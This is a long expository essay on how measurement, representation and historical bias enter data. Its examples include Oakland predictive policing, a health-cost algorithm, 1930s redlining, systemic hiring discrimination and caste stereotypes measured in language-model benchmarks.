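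The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but police had recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in two areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, than elsewhere. The residents of both areas were largely non-white and poor.

Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software. For every day of 2011, the algorithm predicted the rate of drug crime in each square and flagged the squares with the highest rates for extra patrols. Black people would have experienced this targeted policing at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. In another simulation, patrols discovered 20% more crime wherever they went, and those discoveries were fed into later predictions.

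*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) cites the Oakland study as evidence about "historically biased recorded data". By the two tests, though, the Oakland study mostly demonstrates measurement bias. If the survey estimates are right, perfect records of drug use would remove most of the two-to-one difference. Densely populated areas would still get more patrols because they contain more drug users. For crimes whose true rates differ more between neighbourhoods, perhaps including burglary, more of the disparity would remain, and some of what remained could be historical bias.

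Lum discussed some of the study's limits in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016). The estimates place drug users where they live, but people also use drugs elsewhere. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than sales, which are less likely to happen near home. PredPol said that it did not predict drug crime, and The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study did not involve the company's predictions. The Oakland result is therefore good evidence that police records can misplace drug crime, but weaker evidence about what any police force did with the software.

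Training a predictive policing system on crimes that victims report, instead of those that police discover, can replace one measurement bias with another. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated this for Bogotá using a survey of about 10,000 residents, which asked whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. Because victims reported crimes more often in some districts than in others, predicted hot spots moved from districts with high crime and low reporting to districts with high reporting and sometimes only medium crime. This could leave too few police where people needed them.

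Later work also casts doubt on the assumption that arrests always overstate crime by Black people. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 American states. Within a state, arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for Black and white offenders. For robbery and assault, they were generally higher for white offenders, largely because police made arrests in a smaller share of cases in jurisdictions where a larger share of offenders were Black. One explanation they offer is that police put less effort into less serious violence against Black victims. Some of Semsar and colleagues' simulations of Baltimore drifted towards over-policing white neighbourhoods.

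The error can still be large when one adds up different crimes. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, used arrest records from Harris County, Texas, to study four tools that score a person's risk of reoffending. They first compared Black and white people of the same sex and similar age with similar arrest records. Black people's scores were higher by 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's range. They then estimated total offences, including unrecorded ones, by dividing arrests for each group and type of crime by the chance that such a crime leads to arrest. If 10 arrests represent 200 offences in one group and 100 in another, the same arrest record represents twice as many offences in the first group. When they matched people on estimated offences instead, the gap grew to 4.5% to 11.0%. The exact figures are uncertain because the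 unrecorded offences are partly synthetic and rely on national surveys. But using arrests to check a tool trained on arrests will miss much of the problem.

Recording more facts about each person can also make predictions of the true outcome worse when the label is a proxy, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. Suppose two people have identical criminal records, but one lives where police patrol heavily. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there detect a larger share of them, but is more likely to be arrested in future. A model trained to predict arrest will use the address to raise that person's risk score when it should lower it.

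### Health spending as a stand-in for health need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial system in use and had access to its inputs, outputs and objective, which researchers rarely get. American health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. It took in insurance claims, excluded race, and predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically.

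The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The score was close to calibrated by race as a prediction of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the score was far from calibrated by race as a measure of health. Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poverty, difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices.

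To test the effect of the label, they trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of those above the 97th percentile when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost, such as that of emergency visits, and 26.7%, nearly double the first figure, when it predicted active chronic conditions.

A more famous pair of figures, 17.7% and 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. People often credit this larger change to relabelling, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does. The simulation shows how many places would go to different patients if Black and white patients with the same score were equally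 ill. None of the labels the researchers tried achieved this.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Using an experimental label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Better measurement of need can therefore remove most of the tendency to rank Black patients below equally sick white patients, but not the difference in health itself. Black patients in the sample had an average of 1.90 active chronic illnesses, compared with 1.20 for white patients, and a perfect record would also show a gap. That gap might be even wider, because Black patients had fewer outpatient visits and so perhaps fewer chances to be diagnosed.

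As with crime counts, whether this remaining gap is historical bias depends on how the data are used. A programme for sick people needs data that show the gap, but if a life insurer used the same data to set prices, people whose illnesses stem from poverty or discrimination would pay more.

The diagnosis of the spending data can similarly change with the model's purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, because one aim of the programme was to save money. An insurer that only wants to forecast its budget needs to predict spending, which the records measure well. For that purpose, the $1,801 gap is an accurate record of unequal access to care. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that socioeconomic status and access to insurance play a central role in racial differences in American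 health spending. A better label would not change either of these. Insurance can't be the whole explanation for the gap, however, since everyone in the 2019 study had it.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

A wrong diagnosis can waste money or do harm. Suppose the employer assumes that group B's low ratings come from bad schools when they really come from prejudiced managers. It might pay for courses its workers don't need, while the managers keep underrating them. If it makes the opposite mistake, and raises everyone's ratings when the workers lack training, it puts people into jobs they can't yet do.

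A real difference and a false one can look the same in the records, so the Oakland and health-spending studies both relied on a second source that did not share the first one's faults. Lum and Isaac had a health survey, which did not depend on police records. Obermeyer and colleagues had laboratory results and blood pressure readings as well as bills. Developers who have only the original records must partly guess whether a difference is real.

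Representation bias generally calls for more or different people in the sample, while measurement bias calls for better features or labels. Correcting one may do nothing to correct the other. Suresh and Guttag warn that a developer who fixes the sample is implicitly assuming that the measurements are acceptable. With historical bias, the records may contain no errors to correct, so the options are to alter the data on purpose, alter the decision, or change the conditions that produced the difference. Mitchell and colleagues add that historical bias may have no technical solution.

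When measurement error and historical bias occur together, it is better to correct the measurement first, as far as possible. In the example of the prejudiced managers, an employer that treated the whole 25-point gap as historical would mistake 13 points of measurement error for a real difference. After correcting the measurement, the employer can ask whether the remaining 12 points conflict with its values.

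### Is there a true amount of crime or merit?

The first test assumes a definite quantity to measure. A critic might object that crime and merit are not definite quantities, because legislators define crime and employers define merit. If those definitions favour some groups, it seems arbitrary to say that the police have measured crime badly but the legislature has merely defined it. Mitchell and colleagues accept that the two kinds of bias overlap in arrest data, where racist policing produces the measurement error.

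Some decisions about records are hard to classify. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type. Mitchell and colleagues also mention a pretrial tool that stops counting missed court dates against a defendant after a certain time. Neither rule makes the record more accurate, and a lender might predict better with the old bankruptcy included. The rules are based on a view about how long people should be held accountable for their past.

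But the distinction still holds in some cases despite the objection. Whatever one thinks of drug laws, they define possession clearly enough for a survey to estimate how common it is, and Oakland's police records were a poor guide to where it happened. Someone who believes that possession should be legal has a different complaint, which better records would not resolve. Likewise, health spending can be a bad measure of need but a good measure of cost, and these judgments don't conflict once people say which of the two they want to measure.

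The objection is stronger for a quality like a candidate's suitability. Raters might prefer a confident manner, which more men than women have, and the laboratory might consider confidence part of being a good technician. The ratings could then be either an inaccurate measure of skill at the bench or an accurate measure of what the laboratory has decided to value. Until the laboratory states and defends what the job requires, "perfect measurement" has no clear meaning and the first test can't be applied.

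## How discrimination shapes records before anyone collects data

An employer may decide what a job requires and measure it well, but even accurate records of its applicants will reflect years of decisions by teachers, landlords, banks and earlier employers. Some of those decisions were discriminatory, and economists have traced the effects of a few into present-day data.

### Four ways into a record

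Discrimination changes people's circumstances, which models then use as features. Hellman gives the example of Darnell, who earns less than he otherwise would because employers invited him to fewer interviews and let his race affect how they saw his credentials. When he applies for a mortgage, the salary on the form is correct. A lender that stopped using income might turn to credit history, health and marital status, but job discrimination may have affected those too.

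Discrimination can also change the later outcomes that are recorded as labels. Mitchell and colleagues point out that refusing one member of a family a loan may make it harder for another to repay theirs. If a bank turned down a woman's brother because of his race and she then defaults on her own loan, the bank's record of her default is accurate, and a model will learn from it as it would from any other default.

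Some organisations store their past decisions and use them as labels. In the 1930s, appraisers graded American neighbourhoods by lending risk for a federal agency. *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021) reproduces one file, which says that an area of Tacoma, Washington, "might be classed as a 'low yellow' area if not for" its Black and immigrant residents. The area got a D, the worst grade. The file correctly records the appraiser's decision, but the grade may be a poor measure of whether borrowers there would have repaid. A model trained to reproduce such grades would learn to mark down areas with Black residents, and it would do well when tested on other grades from the same appraisers.

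Unequal power also affects who writes about whom. Thousands of local brokers and appraisers contributed to the grading, and eight of the 14 people who reviewed the Cleveland-area map were appraisers or came from local lenders. The official appraisal manual described a typical C neighbourhood as one with "infiltration of a lower grade population". A language model trained on these documents would learn how property professionals wrote about residents, but not what residents thought of them. Photograph collections can be one-sided in the same way if one group chooses the subjects and writes the captions.

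### Redlining and the price of a house

The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), which the US government set up during the Great Depression to refinance mortgages, drew maps of 239 cities between 1935 and 1940. It graded neighbourhoods from A for the safest to D for the riskiest, based on the age and price of the housing but also on residents' race, ethnicity and immigration status. The D areas were red, which is probably where the word "redlining" comes from. Redlining is the practice of denying people credit because of who lives in their neighbourhood.

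C and D neighbourhoods already differed before the maps existed, so later differences between them don't by themselves show that the maps had an effect. In 1930, houses just inside the future D areas were worth less than those across the border, and fewer residents owned their homes. The appraisers often put borders where neighbourhoods were already growing further apart, so a before-and-after comparison of the two sides could mistake that trend for an effect of the maps.

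To deal with this, Aaronson and colleagues used maps of 149 cities and census data from 1910 to 2010. They compared quarter-mile-wide strips on either side of each border. For a comparison group, they laid a grid over every city and used the grid lines that did not coincide with real borders. They used the differences between the two sides in 1910, 1920 and 1930 to estimate the probability *p* that a line with those differences would be a real border, and gave each grid line the weight *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4, and a probability of 0.2 gives 0.25. After weighting, the two sides of the grid lines had differed, and had been diverging, about as much as the two sides of real borders.

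If *H* is the gap between the two sides of HOLC borders and *G* is the gap across the weighted grid lines, the estimated effect in year *t* is

(*H*ₜ − *H*₁₉₃₀) − (*G*ₜ − *G*₁₉₃₀)

The Black share of the population was 6.2 percentage points higher on the D side of D–C borders in 1930 and 11.3 points higher in 1970, an increase of 5.1 points. Across the grid lines, the gap fell by 6.0 points over the same period, from 5.3 to −0.7. The estimated effect for 1970 is the difference between these two changes, or 11.1 points.

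Housing followed a similar course. The gap in home ownership at D–C borders stayed at 3 to 4 percentage points until 1980 and then fell to 1 or 2, while the gap at the grid lines soon closed. House values on the D side were about 16 log points lower in 1930 (a log point is roughly 1%), 27 lower in 1980 and 2.6 lower in 2010. The effects were often larger and lasted longer between B and C areas, even though hardly any Black people had lived in either before the maps.

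Two further tests used arbitrary features of the agency's work. Appraisers seem to have drawn some borders only to close a shape on the map. Aaronson and colleagues looked for these by selecting the borders with the lowest predicted probability in their model. The two sides of these borders had been nearly identical before 1940, but gaps opened afterwards there too. The second test used the agency's rule of mapping only cities with at least 40,000 people. In 1930, home ownership averaged 48% in 27 mapped cities just above that size and 46% in 26 unmapped cities just below it. By 1980, it averaged 55% in the mapped cities and 58% in the unmapped ones. A similar comparison at 25,000 people, where no rule applied, showed no such relative decline.

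Aaronson and colleagues think the main cause was restricted credit. With fewer people able to borrow, demand and prices fell, and owners had less reason to maintain a house worth less than the cost of replacing it. Some families who couldn't get a mortgage bought on contract instead. They didn't own the house until the last payment and could lose everything they had paid if they broke the terms. After a few decades, a low valuation of a house in a D area could be accurate.

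### Were the maps responsible?

Historians disagree about how many lenders saw the maps. According to Aaronson and colleagues, Hillier (2003) argued that the agency kept the maps confidential and allowed only 50 to 60 copies of each, while Woods (2012) argued that officials spread the same grading method throughout the lending industry.

Cragun and Barnett (2025), in *The Impact of 1930s Maps of Mortgage Risk on Modern Home Ownership*, compared neighbouring blocks in Birmingham, Alabama. In 2010, people in the lower-graded blocks were less likely to own their homes, but the same was true in 1940, when the maps were too new to have had much effect. Cragun and Barnett conclude that border studies often severely overestimate the maps' effects. This is a strong objection to studies that assume the two sides of a border started out equal, but a weaker one to the work of Aaronson and colleagues,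 who found the same early differences and built their comparison group to match them, although they could match only on what the census recorded.

Other researchers whom Cragun and Barnett cite blame the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured mortgages and had its own maps. In its manuals, the FHA warned against "undesirable racial or nationality groups", and by 1949 it insured the mortgages on a third of newly built homes. In Chicago, the one city where Aaronson and colleagues could compare the two agencies' maps, about 82% of the population lived in areas with the same grade on both. Where the maps share a border, comparing the areas on either side can't separate the effects of the two agencies. The FHA alone is a harder explanation to fit to the 40,000 cut-off, unless it also treated cities above and below that size differently, but this evidence comes from only 53 small cities.

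The case that discriminatory credit policy lowered home ownership and house values is therefore stronger than the case that the HOLC maps in particular did so. The broader claim is also the one that matters most for explaining today's property data.

### What reaches a credit file

The effect on house values appears most directly in a mortgage application, through the value of the property and the deposit a family can raise by selling its old home. A credit file lists a person's debts, payments and applications for credit, but not the price of a parent's house. Lower home ownership can still affect the file by leaving more people without a record of repaying a mortgage.

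Aaronson and colleagues linked the HOLC maps to credit bureau data in a 2017 version of their study and included credit scores among the outcomes in the 2019 version, but the 2021 article focuses on housing and segregation. The best evidence on the individual fields of a credit file is about group differences in general. In *Credit Access in the United States* (2026), Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues linked credit records to census data for the whole US population. By age 25, Black adults, people from low-income families and people raised in the Southeast or Appalachia already had significantly lower credit scores than others.

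| Field | Typical difference for the groups with lower scores |
|---|---|
| Missed payments | More, and the main source of the gap in scores |
| Balances | Smaller |
| Credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use) | Higher |
| Inquiries (lenders' checks after an application) | More |

According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, which describes the same research, the trouble typically begins with small debts such as an unpaid phone or utility bill.

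These findings make it less likely that lost housing wealth alone explains the gaps in missed payments. Bakker and colleagues found that income and wealth account for at most 10–35% of these gaps between groups. By studying people who moved, they estimated that childhood exposure to a place accounts for about half of the differences between hometowns. Redlining could have affected missed payments through neighbourhoods in this way, but their evidence about places covers whole counties, and no study in this literature has traced the effect of a neighbourhood's 1930s grade through to missed payments.

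Discrimination can also make a credit file uninformative. If banks refused to lend to someone, that person has had fewer chances to show that they repay. Mitchell and colleagues add that immigrant communities have often used informal loans, which don't appear in the file even when people repay them in full. This omission is measurement bias, and better records could reduce it.

### Direct and systemic discrimination

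Employers, lenders and courts often base decisions on records that earlier decisions have shaped. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024) separates discrimination in such decisions into two kinds. Direct discrimination is a difference in how a decision-maker treats people from two groups who have the same record. Systemic discrimination works through differences in the record itself, which arise from direct discrimination elsewhere. Total discrimination is the sum of the two, for people who began with the same qualifications.

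Let *A*(*g*, *s*) be the chance that an employer offers a job to a person from group *g* with record *s*. Let E*w* and E*b* be averages over the records that white and Black applicants actually have. Then

total = E*w*[*A*(*w*, *s*)] − E*b*[*A*(*b*, *s*)]

direct = E*w*[*A*(*w*, *s*) − *A*(*b*, *s*)]

systemic = E*w*[*A*(*b*, *s*)] − E*b*[*A*(*b*, *s*)]

The systemic part is how much Black applicants would gain if they had white applicants' records and employers kept treating them as they do now.

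Bohren and colleagues sent about 1,000 fictitious applications to American car-industry firms. The names suggested that the applicant was white or Black, and some CVs had one line of relevant work experience. They also asked 107 hiring managers how often a callback leads to an offer. The answers averaged 55% for applicants without experience and 71% for those with it, and did not differ significantly by race.

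If a person without experience applies for eight jobs, and we assume for simplicity that each application succeeds or fails independently, their chance of getting at least one offer is 1 − (1 − *q*)⁸, where *q* is the chance of an offer from one application.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Callbacks without experience | 25.6% | 13.2% |
| Callbacks with experience | 31% | 27% |
| Offers per application without experience | 14.1% | 7.3% |
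| Offers per application with experience | 22.0% | 19.2% |
| Gain experience after eight applications | 70% | 45% |

When everyone then applies for a second job, white applicants get offers from about 19.6% of applications and Black applicants from 12.7%, a gap of 7 points. If 70% of the Black applicants had experience instead of 45%, they would get offers from 15.6%. Direct discrimination therefore accounts for about 4 points of the gap and systemic discrimination for the other 3. Bohren and colleagues themselves calculate that the systemic part is nearly half of the total for a median number of openings.

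The systemic part of discrimination depends on the local job market. Few people of either race gain experience when there is a single opening, and nearly everyone does when there are 50. The two groups' records differ most when the number of openings is between those extremes.

Bohren and colleagues chose firms where an earlier study had found the largest racial gaps in callbacks. The careers were also imaginary, since no fictitious applicant actually worked at one firm before applying to the next. The experiment is therefore better evidence that discrimination can build up in this way than of how much it builds up across the American economy.

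### Why identical files hide the systemic part

Bohren and colleagues' comparison of experienced applicants amounts to a standard audit, in which applications differ only in the name. The gap in callbacks between these applicants was 4 points. That gap does not account for people who never got the experience, because giving both applicants the same record removes the systemic part of discrimination from the comparison.

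The same applies to testing a model by changing only an applicant's group. The invented employer's model would pass with zero direct discrimination, because it gives certificate holders from groups A and B the same score. Yet the employer hires 60% of A and 30% of B, and if the schools' exclusion of B caused the whole difference in certificates, the entire 30-point gap is systemic discrimination.

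The size of the systemic part of discrimination depends on which earlier decisions the researcher includes, so studies of the same question can reach different results and all be right. Bohren and colleagues imagine three economists studying whether doctors recommend cancer screening equally often to Black and white patients. The first gives doctors identical files and finds slight discrimination against white patients. The second has patients give identical answers to a nurse, who writes the file. Nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious language, so this economist finds slight discrimination against Black patients. The third compares patients with the same cancer status and finds a large gap against Black patients, who know less about their relatives' illnesses because their families saw doctors less often.

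The systemic part can include both of Hellman's kinds of injustice, the kind that makes records wrong and the kind that records reflect correctly. Bohren and colleagues' hiring experiment can't distinguish between the two, because callbacks don't show whether a line of experience on a résumé made anyone better at the job.

### How much of a gap comes from discrimination?

Sceptics object that groups differ for many reasons, including age, region, family and personal choice, and that nobody can say how much of a gap is due to discrimination. This objection has some merit. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) cites research linking redlined areas to worse health, more violent victimisation and more killings by police, but these correlations could partly reflect whatever made the areas poor before the redlining maps were drawn.

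A gap can have more than one valid division into causes. The 7-point gap in job offers splits into 4 points of direct discrimination and 3 of systemic discrimination when the direct part is an average over white applicants' records. An average over Black applicants' records is equally legitimate and gives about 5 and 2. The direct part is larger because more Black applicants lack experience, and employers discriminate most against people without it. Bohren and colleagues suggest averaging the two answers, which is a sensible convention, but the division is still arbitrary.

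Researchers can often estimate whether a particular decision changed a particular kind of entry in the records, and by roughly how much. To do this, they need people who escaped the decision for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as living in a city of 39,000, just below the population cutoff for redlining maps, or having a name that an experimenter assigned at random. They also need to check that the groups were similar beforehand. Without such a comparison, it is reasonable to doubt that the decision caused the difference. Even a good estimate applies to groups, and can't show that a given applicant's low house value resulted from redlining.

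Aaronson and colleagues estimate that redlining maps account for 15–30% of the difference in home ownership between C and D neighbourhoods from 1950 to 1980, and 40% of the difference in house values. After 1980, the maps account for no more than 20% of either. The rest may include the effects of other discrimination, such as covenants that barred Black buyers and government decisions about where to put highways and public housing. Nobody has a comparable estimate for all of these together. If a lender adjusted its data to fit its values by removing only the maps' effects, it would leave at least 80% of the post-1980 gaps in the data, without knowing how much of the remainder was due to other discrimination.

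## Caste in India: the records and what models learn from them

American mortgage lenders must report applicants' race to the government, so researchers can compare how lenders treat different groups. Indian credit reports don't record caste, and private employers in India seldom ask about it. Credit and employment files can still contain a good deal of information about caste, and so can the text that language models learn from.

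Caste is a hereditary ranking that has long shaped Indians' work and marriages. Hindu tradition has four broad classes: Brahmins (priests and scholars), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers and artisans). Below them were people treated as "untouchable", many of whom now call themselves Dalits. In practice, Indians belong to more than 3,000 smaller castes and subcastes, and Muslims, Sikhs and Christians have castes too. The government groups people into Scheduled Castes (mostly Dalits), Scheduled Tribes (tribal communities outside the caste system), Other Backward Classes (disadvantaged castes in the middle) and General castes (everyone else), according to *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025).

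### Values written into law

India's constitution came into force in 1950. Articles 14 to 17 guarantee equality before the law, forbid the state to discriminate by caste, promise equal opportunity in public employment, and abolish untouchability, though not caste itself. Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues (2025) use these articles in *AMBEDKAR* to steer a language model's choice of words.

The constitution also allows reservations, which are quotas in public jobs and education. The central government reserves 15% of posts for Scheduled Castes, 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes and 27% for Other Backward Classes. Since 2019 it has reserved a further 10% for poorer people outside those groups.

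A developer working for an Indian public university therefore has unusually clear guidance about the intended world, but two of the law's requirements are hard to combine in one model. Officials must not hold a person's caste against them, which suggests leaving caste out, and they must fill the quotas, which requires knowing each applicant's caste. A private company has less guidance because reservations do not generally apply to it.

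### Caste in a file with no caste column

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) lists the usual proxies for caste: surnames, locations, educational institutions, occupations, and how people write about merit and affirmative action. Surnames are often the easiest to use. Sharma and Iyer suggest a Brahmin family, and Valmiki suggests a community forced into sanitation work. Some surnames, such as Kumar, reveal much less because they are common in many castes.

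Several weak clues can combine into a fairly good guess. Suppose that one loan applicant in five is Dalit, so the odds that a given applicant is Dalit are 1 to 4. Each clue multiplies the odds by how much more common it is among Dalits than among other applicants.

| What the lender can see | How many times as common among Dalits | Odds of being Dalit | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
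| Surname | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Neighbourhood | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Occupation | 2 | 6 to 1 | 86% |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the clues are independent within each group. In reality, people with the same surname often live near each other and do similar work, so the second and third clues would add less information. A model can use the same clues without making this guess explicitly.

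Caste could also affect a credit file through wealth. A family kept from owning land has less to offer as security, much as families in redlined American neighbourhoods had less valuable houses. This effect is plausible, but measuring it would take careful comparisons like those economists have made for redlining.

Police and prison records are more directly connected to caste. The colonial Criminal Tribes Act of 1871 let officials register whole communities as hereditary criminals. India repealed it soon after independence, but states passed laws on "habitual offenders" that police have used against some of the same communities. Some prisons also kept recording inmates' caste and assigning work by it. In 2024, the Supreme Court held this unconstitutional and ordered prisons to delete the caste column from their registers. Deleting the column removes an easy way to discriminate, but the registers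 still contain surnames and home addresses, which can indicate caste.

### Job applications and emergency calls

In *The Legacy of Social Exclusion* (2007), Sukhadeo Thorat and Paul Attewell tested whether employers treat job applicants differently depending on their names. They answered 548 newspaper advertisements for private-sector jobs with 4,808 applications from invented candidates who had high-caste Hindu, Dalit or Muslim names. Among equally qualified candidates, the odds of a callback were 0.67 times as high for a Dalit name as for a high-caste Hindu name, and 0.33 times as high for a Muslim name. If employers called back 10% of the high-caste applicants, for example, they would call back about 7% of the Dalit ones.

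The experiment is good evidence of direct discrimination, because the researchers chose the names and kept the qualifications equal. But it is old and covered only jobs advertised in English-language newspapers. Its relevance to training data depends on how a developer uses the results of such hiring. A label of "was called back" understates Dalit candidates' suitability, which is measurement bias. Years of experience, used as a feature, may be recorded correctly, but some Dalit candidates have less experience because employers ignored their earlier applications. This is historical bias, and correcting the callback label would not remove it.

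Vidushi Marda and Shivangi Narayan examined police data in *Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System* (2020). Delhi Police had announced CMAPS, a system that would map crime hot spots using calls to the emergency number. India's freedom of information law has wide exemptions for law enforcement, so little was known about what the system did. Marda and Narayan observed how the police collected the data and found that biases in that collection could pass into the system's maps.

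Emergency calls, like victims' reports in Bogotá, give a distorted map of crime because they also depend on who has a phone, who trusts the police and how an officer classifies the call. Residents of a poor settlement might call often because they have no private guards, or rarely because they expect no help. The Delhi study shows how errors could enter the system, but it did not measure how many extra patrols or arrests any caste faced as a result.

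### Why American methods transfer badly

Most methods for testing whether a model is fair come from the United States and Europe, where researchers have concentrated on race and gender. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues used 36 interviews and an analysis of systems in use in India to examine how well these methods suit the country. They identified three obstacles. Data often misrepresent people, partly because many Indians are not online and families may share a phone. Developers hold systems for Indian users to lower standards. People also tend to see AI as a sign of progress, which discourages them from questioning it.

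The first obstacle undermines a common American remedy, comparing a model's results for each group and adjusting them. If a mother and her two sons share a phone, it isn't clear whose creditworthiness a model has estimated from the phone's history, and adjusting the score by group will not fix that.

Caste is also hard to fit into a comparison of two groups. Seth and colleagues had to check caste names against central and state government lists, because a caste's official category can depend on the state. Caste associations also depend on the topic. G S, S and colleagues (2025) point out in *IndiCASA* that a luxurious mansion might suggest a Brahmin or Kshatriya family, while a vegetarian diet suggests Brahmins much more strongly.

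American researchers often change a name to signal race, but Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) argue in *ImplicitBBQ* that names are unreliable signals. One name can convey gender, religion, region and caste at once, so a researcher can't tell which of these the model responded to. Sameer is a Hindu name in some communities and a Muslim name in others.

American methods can still work in India. Thorat and Attewell used a standard American type of experiment, and it worked because they chose names that Indian employers would recognise. The parts that transfer badly are mostly the list of groups, the signals used to identify them and the assumption that someone has recorded each person's group.

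### Filling in the blank

Many tests of language models give the model an incomplete or ambiguous sentence and record which group it chooses. In October 2025, MIT Technology Review published an investigation by Nilesh Christopher that used 105 such sentences about caste from an earlier test, Indian-BhED. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, chose the stereotypical answer in 80 of them, or 76%. It hardly ever refused to complete a sentence, whereas the older GPT-4o had refused many of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions about the findings, but pointed to published information about Sora, its video generator, which the magazine had also tested.

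*DECASTE* (Prashanth Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, 2025) tested models for caste bias in two ways. The models matched castes with words, and they answered questions about people of different castes in everyday social, economic, educational and political scenarios. Bias scores were especially high in comparisons of Dalits and Shudras with the dominant castes.

Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *FairI Tales*. They wrote 20,000 scenario templates with help from sociologists and tried them on 14 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. In one task, models chose the more plausible of two versions of a scenario that differed only in a person's group. When the scenario was a crime or other unlawful act, models picked the Dalit version in nearly 70% of pairings and the Brahmin version in less than 35%. A model with no preference would pick each group about half the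 time.

These averages combine models that behaved very differently. GPT-4o declined to choose in 90% of the negative caste scenarios, and Gemini 1.5 Pro in only 8%. Declining is the right response, since nothing in the scenarios favours either answer. A model that usually declines may therefore do less harm than the choices it does make would suggest.

### When the caste is only implied

Vedula and colleagues tested whether models still avoid stereotypes when a person's group is implied rather than named. They described people by characteristics associated with the group. For example, "Wears Janeu" (a sacred thread) implies a Brahmin. Each question described two people and asked something the text did not answer, such as which of them was a criminal, so the correct answer was "unknown".

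The score for these ambiguous questions is

*S* = (1 − *u*)(2*c* − 1)

where *u* is the share of "unknown" answers and *c* is the share of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype. A model that always says "unknown" scores 0, and so does one that guesses evenly. If a model never says "unknown" and follows the stereotype 80% of the time, it scores 0.60.

That was the average caste score for the eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.71 for Llama-3.3-70B. The averages were lower for socioeconomic status (0.43), age (0.30), region (0.15) and religion (0.11). Two closed models did considerably better on caste than the open ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scored 0.15.

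For most of the other characteristics, the problem nearly disappeared when the question named the group, but it persisted for caste. Llama-3.1-8B still scored 0.48 when the question named the caste, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.41. With fairness instructions and five worked examples in the prompt, the open models' average score fell only to 0.23 for caste, compared with 0.04 or less for gender, region, religion and socioeconomic status.

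Two controls strengthen the result. When the researchers removed the caste clues or replaced them with irrelevant facts, such as owning a blue pen, the open models gave the right answer at least 93% of the time. When the text contained the answer, the models mostly used it, with caste scores between 0.03 and 0.14, so the stereotypes mattered mainly when the answer was missing.

There is less evidence about caste than about the other characteristics. Only 10 people in India checked the 16 candidate caste clues, while 100 people checked the other 124. Each closed model answered only 600 questions, spread over all six characteristics and both ways of stating them, so its caste score could easily change with a larger sample.

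### Is caste the worst case?

IndiCASA reports less alarming results. G S and colleagues asked seven small open-weight models to complete sentences such as "[MASK] family lived in a luxurious mansion". A second program, trained on 2,575 expert-reviewed sentences, classified each completed sentence as stereotypical or the opposite. The bias score is 200 × |*p* − 0.5|, where *p* is the share classified as stereotypical, so 50% gives a score of 0 and 62.5% gives 25.

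In the main results table, caste scores range from about 5 for Gemma-3-1B to 25 for Mistral-8B. Disability scores are higher than caste scores for six of the seven models and reach 50. The accompanying text, however, gives caste scores of 17 instead of 5 for Gemma-3-1B and 33 instead of 24 for Phi-3.5. This discrepancy does not change the finding that the models lean towards stereotypes, but it is a reason to put little weight on the exact scores and the ranking of models.

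Vedula and colleagues did not test disability, so the two studies don't contradict each other about which characteristic shows the worst bias. The studies also measured different things, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other. In IndiCASA, completing a sentence about a mansion with "Dalit" counts as going against the stereotype, while in ImplicitBBQ the right response is to withhold judgement.

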